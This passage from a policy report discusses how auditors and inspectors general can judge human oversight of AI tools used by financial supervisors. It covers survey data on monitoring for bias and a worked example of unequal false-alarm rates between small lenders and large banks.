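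US financial agencies also have inspectors general, who audit them from within but independently of management. The Federal Reserve's inspector general lists the use of AI among the Board's management challenges and follows up on such challenges through audits and evaluations (Federal Reserve OIG, 2025). The council of financial inspectors general publishes a yearly report in which each member describes concerns, recommendations and completed work (CIGFO, 2026). A test of human review would fit naturally in these audits and reports.

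Auditors need measurable goals to judge whether oversight works. FindKnowDo's *FDIC Inspector General Finds Bank Vendor Exam Program Lacking* describes an audit unrelated to AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many US banks, examines companies that provide banks with services such as payment processing. Its inspector general found that the FDIC had set no measurable goals defining success for this programme. If an authority promised human oversight of its AI tools without stating what share of errors reviewers should catch, its auditors would also lack a standard for judging success.

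Other bodies see only part of how the oversight works. In the EU, the European Court of Auditors can examine how efficiently the ECB manages its supervision, and the European Data Protection Supervisor can look into tools that process personal data, such as those used to assess board candidates. Outsiders also review individual cases on appeal, but only when a firm objects.

### The gap in monitoring for bias

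In the Cambridge survey of 114 financial authorities, 5% already collected data on discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias from AI, 36% planned to start within two years, and 59% had no plans to do so. CGAP cites the 59% as the share of authorities that do not monitor AI for these problems, but about 95% were not collecting such data at the time. The survey question was about AI in the financial industry, so these figures do not show how many authorities check their own tools.

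Resch quotes figures that come closer, from the Cambridge SupTech Lab's 2025 report. In it, 6% of authorities conducted regular ethical audits of AI in supervision, 5% published transparency reports, and 37% had no formal governance or ethical framework for it. Only 8.1% named algorithmic bias or discrimination as a challenge. Resch suspects that authorities report few such risks because they don't look for them. This is plausible, though some of these authorities may not use any AI tools yet and so have nothing to audit.

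Bias can matter even when a tool assesses companies. CGAP points out that firms serving poorer customers may be missing from the data or may report data of lower quality. A tool could then raise more false alarms about small rural lenders than about large banks, and supervisors would burden the small lenders with unnecessary questions.

An authority can check for this with the second reviews it already needs, if it draws enough cases from each group. Suppose reviewers look at 200 sound returns from small lenders and 200 from large banks, and find that the tool wrongly flagged 24 of the small lenders' returns and eight of the large banks'. A gap between false alarm rates of 12% and 4% is very unlikely to be chance. The cause may be innocent, such as a form that small lenders find confusing, but they are still wrongly flagged more often. The authority should break down its seeded-error results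 in the same way, because reviewers may correct the tool's mistakes about well-known banks more often than its mistakes about firms they have never visited.

Error rates don't capture every harmful effect. CGAP cites research on Brazil, where the central bank's use of suptech exposed inconsistencies in how banks reported risk. The banks responded by lending less to weaker firms, which hurt those firms' performance, although the supervisor had not asked the banks to change their risk-taking. Because the tool had found real problems, neither an override log nor a seeded-error test would have detected the effect on borrowers. An authority would have to check lending data.
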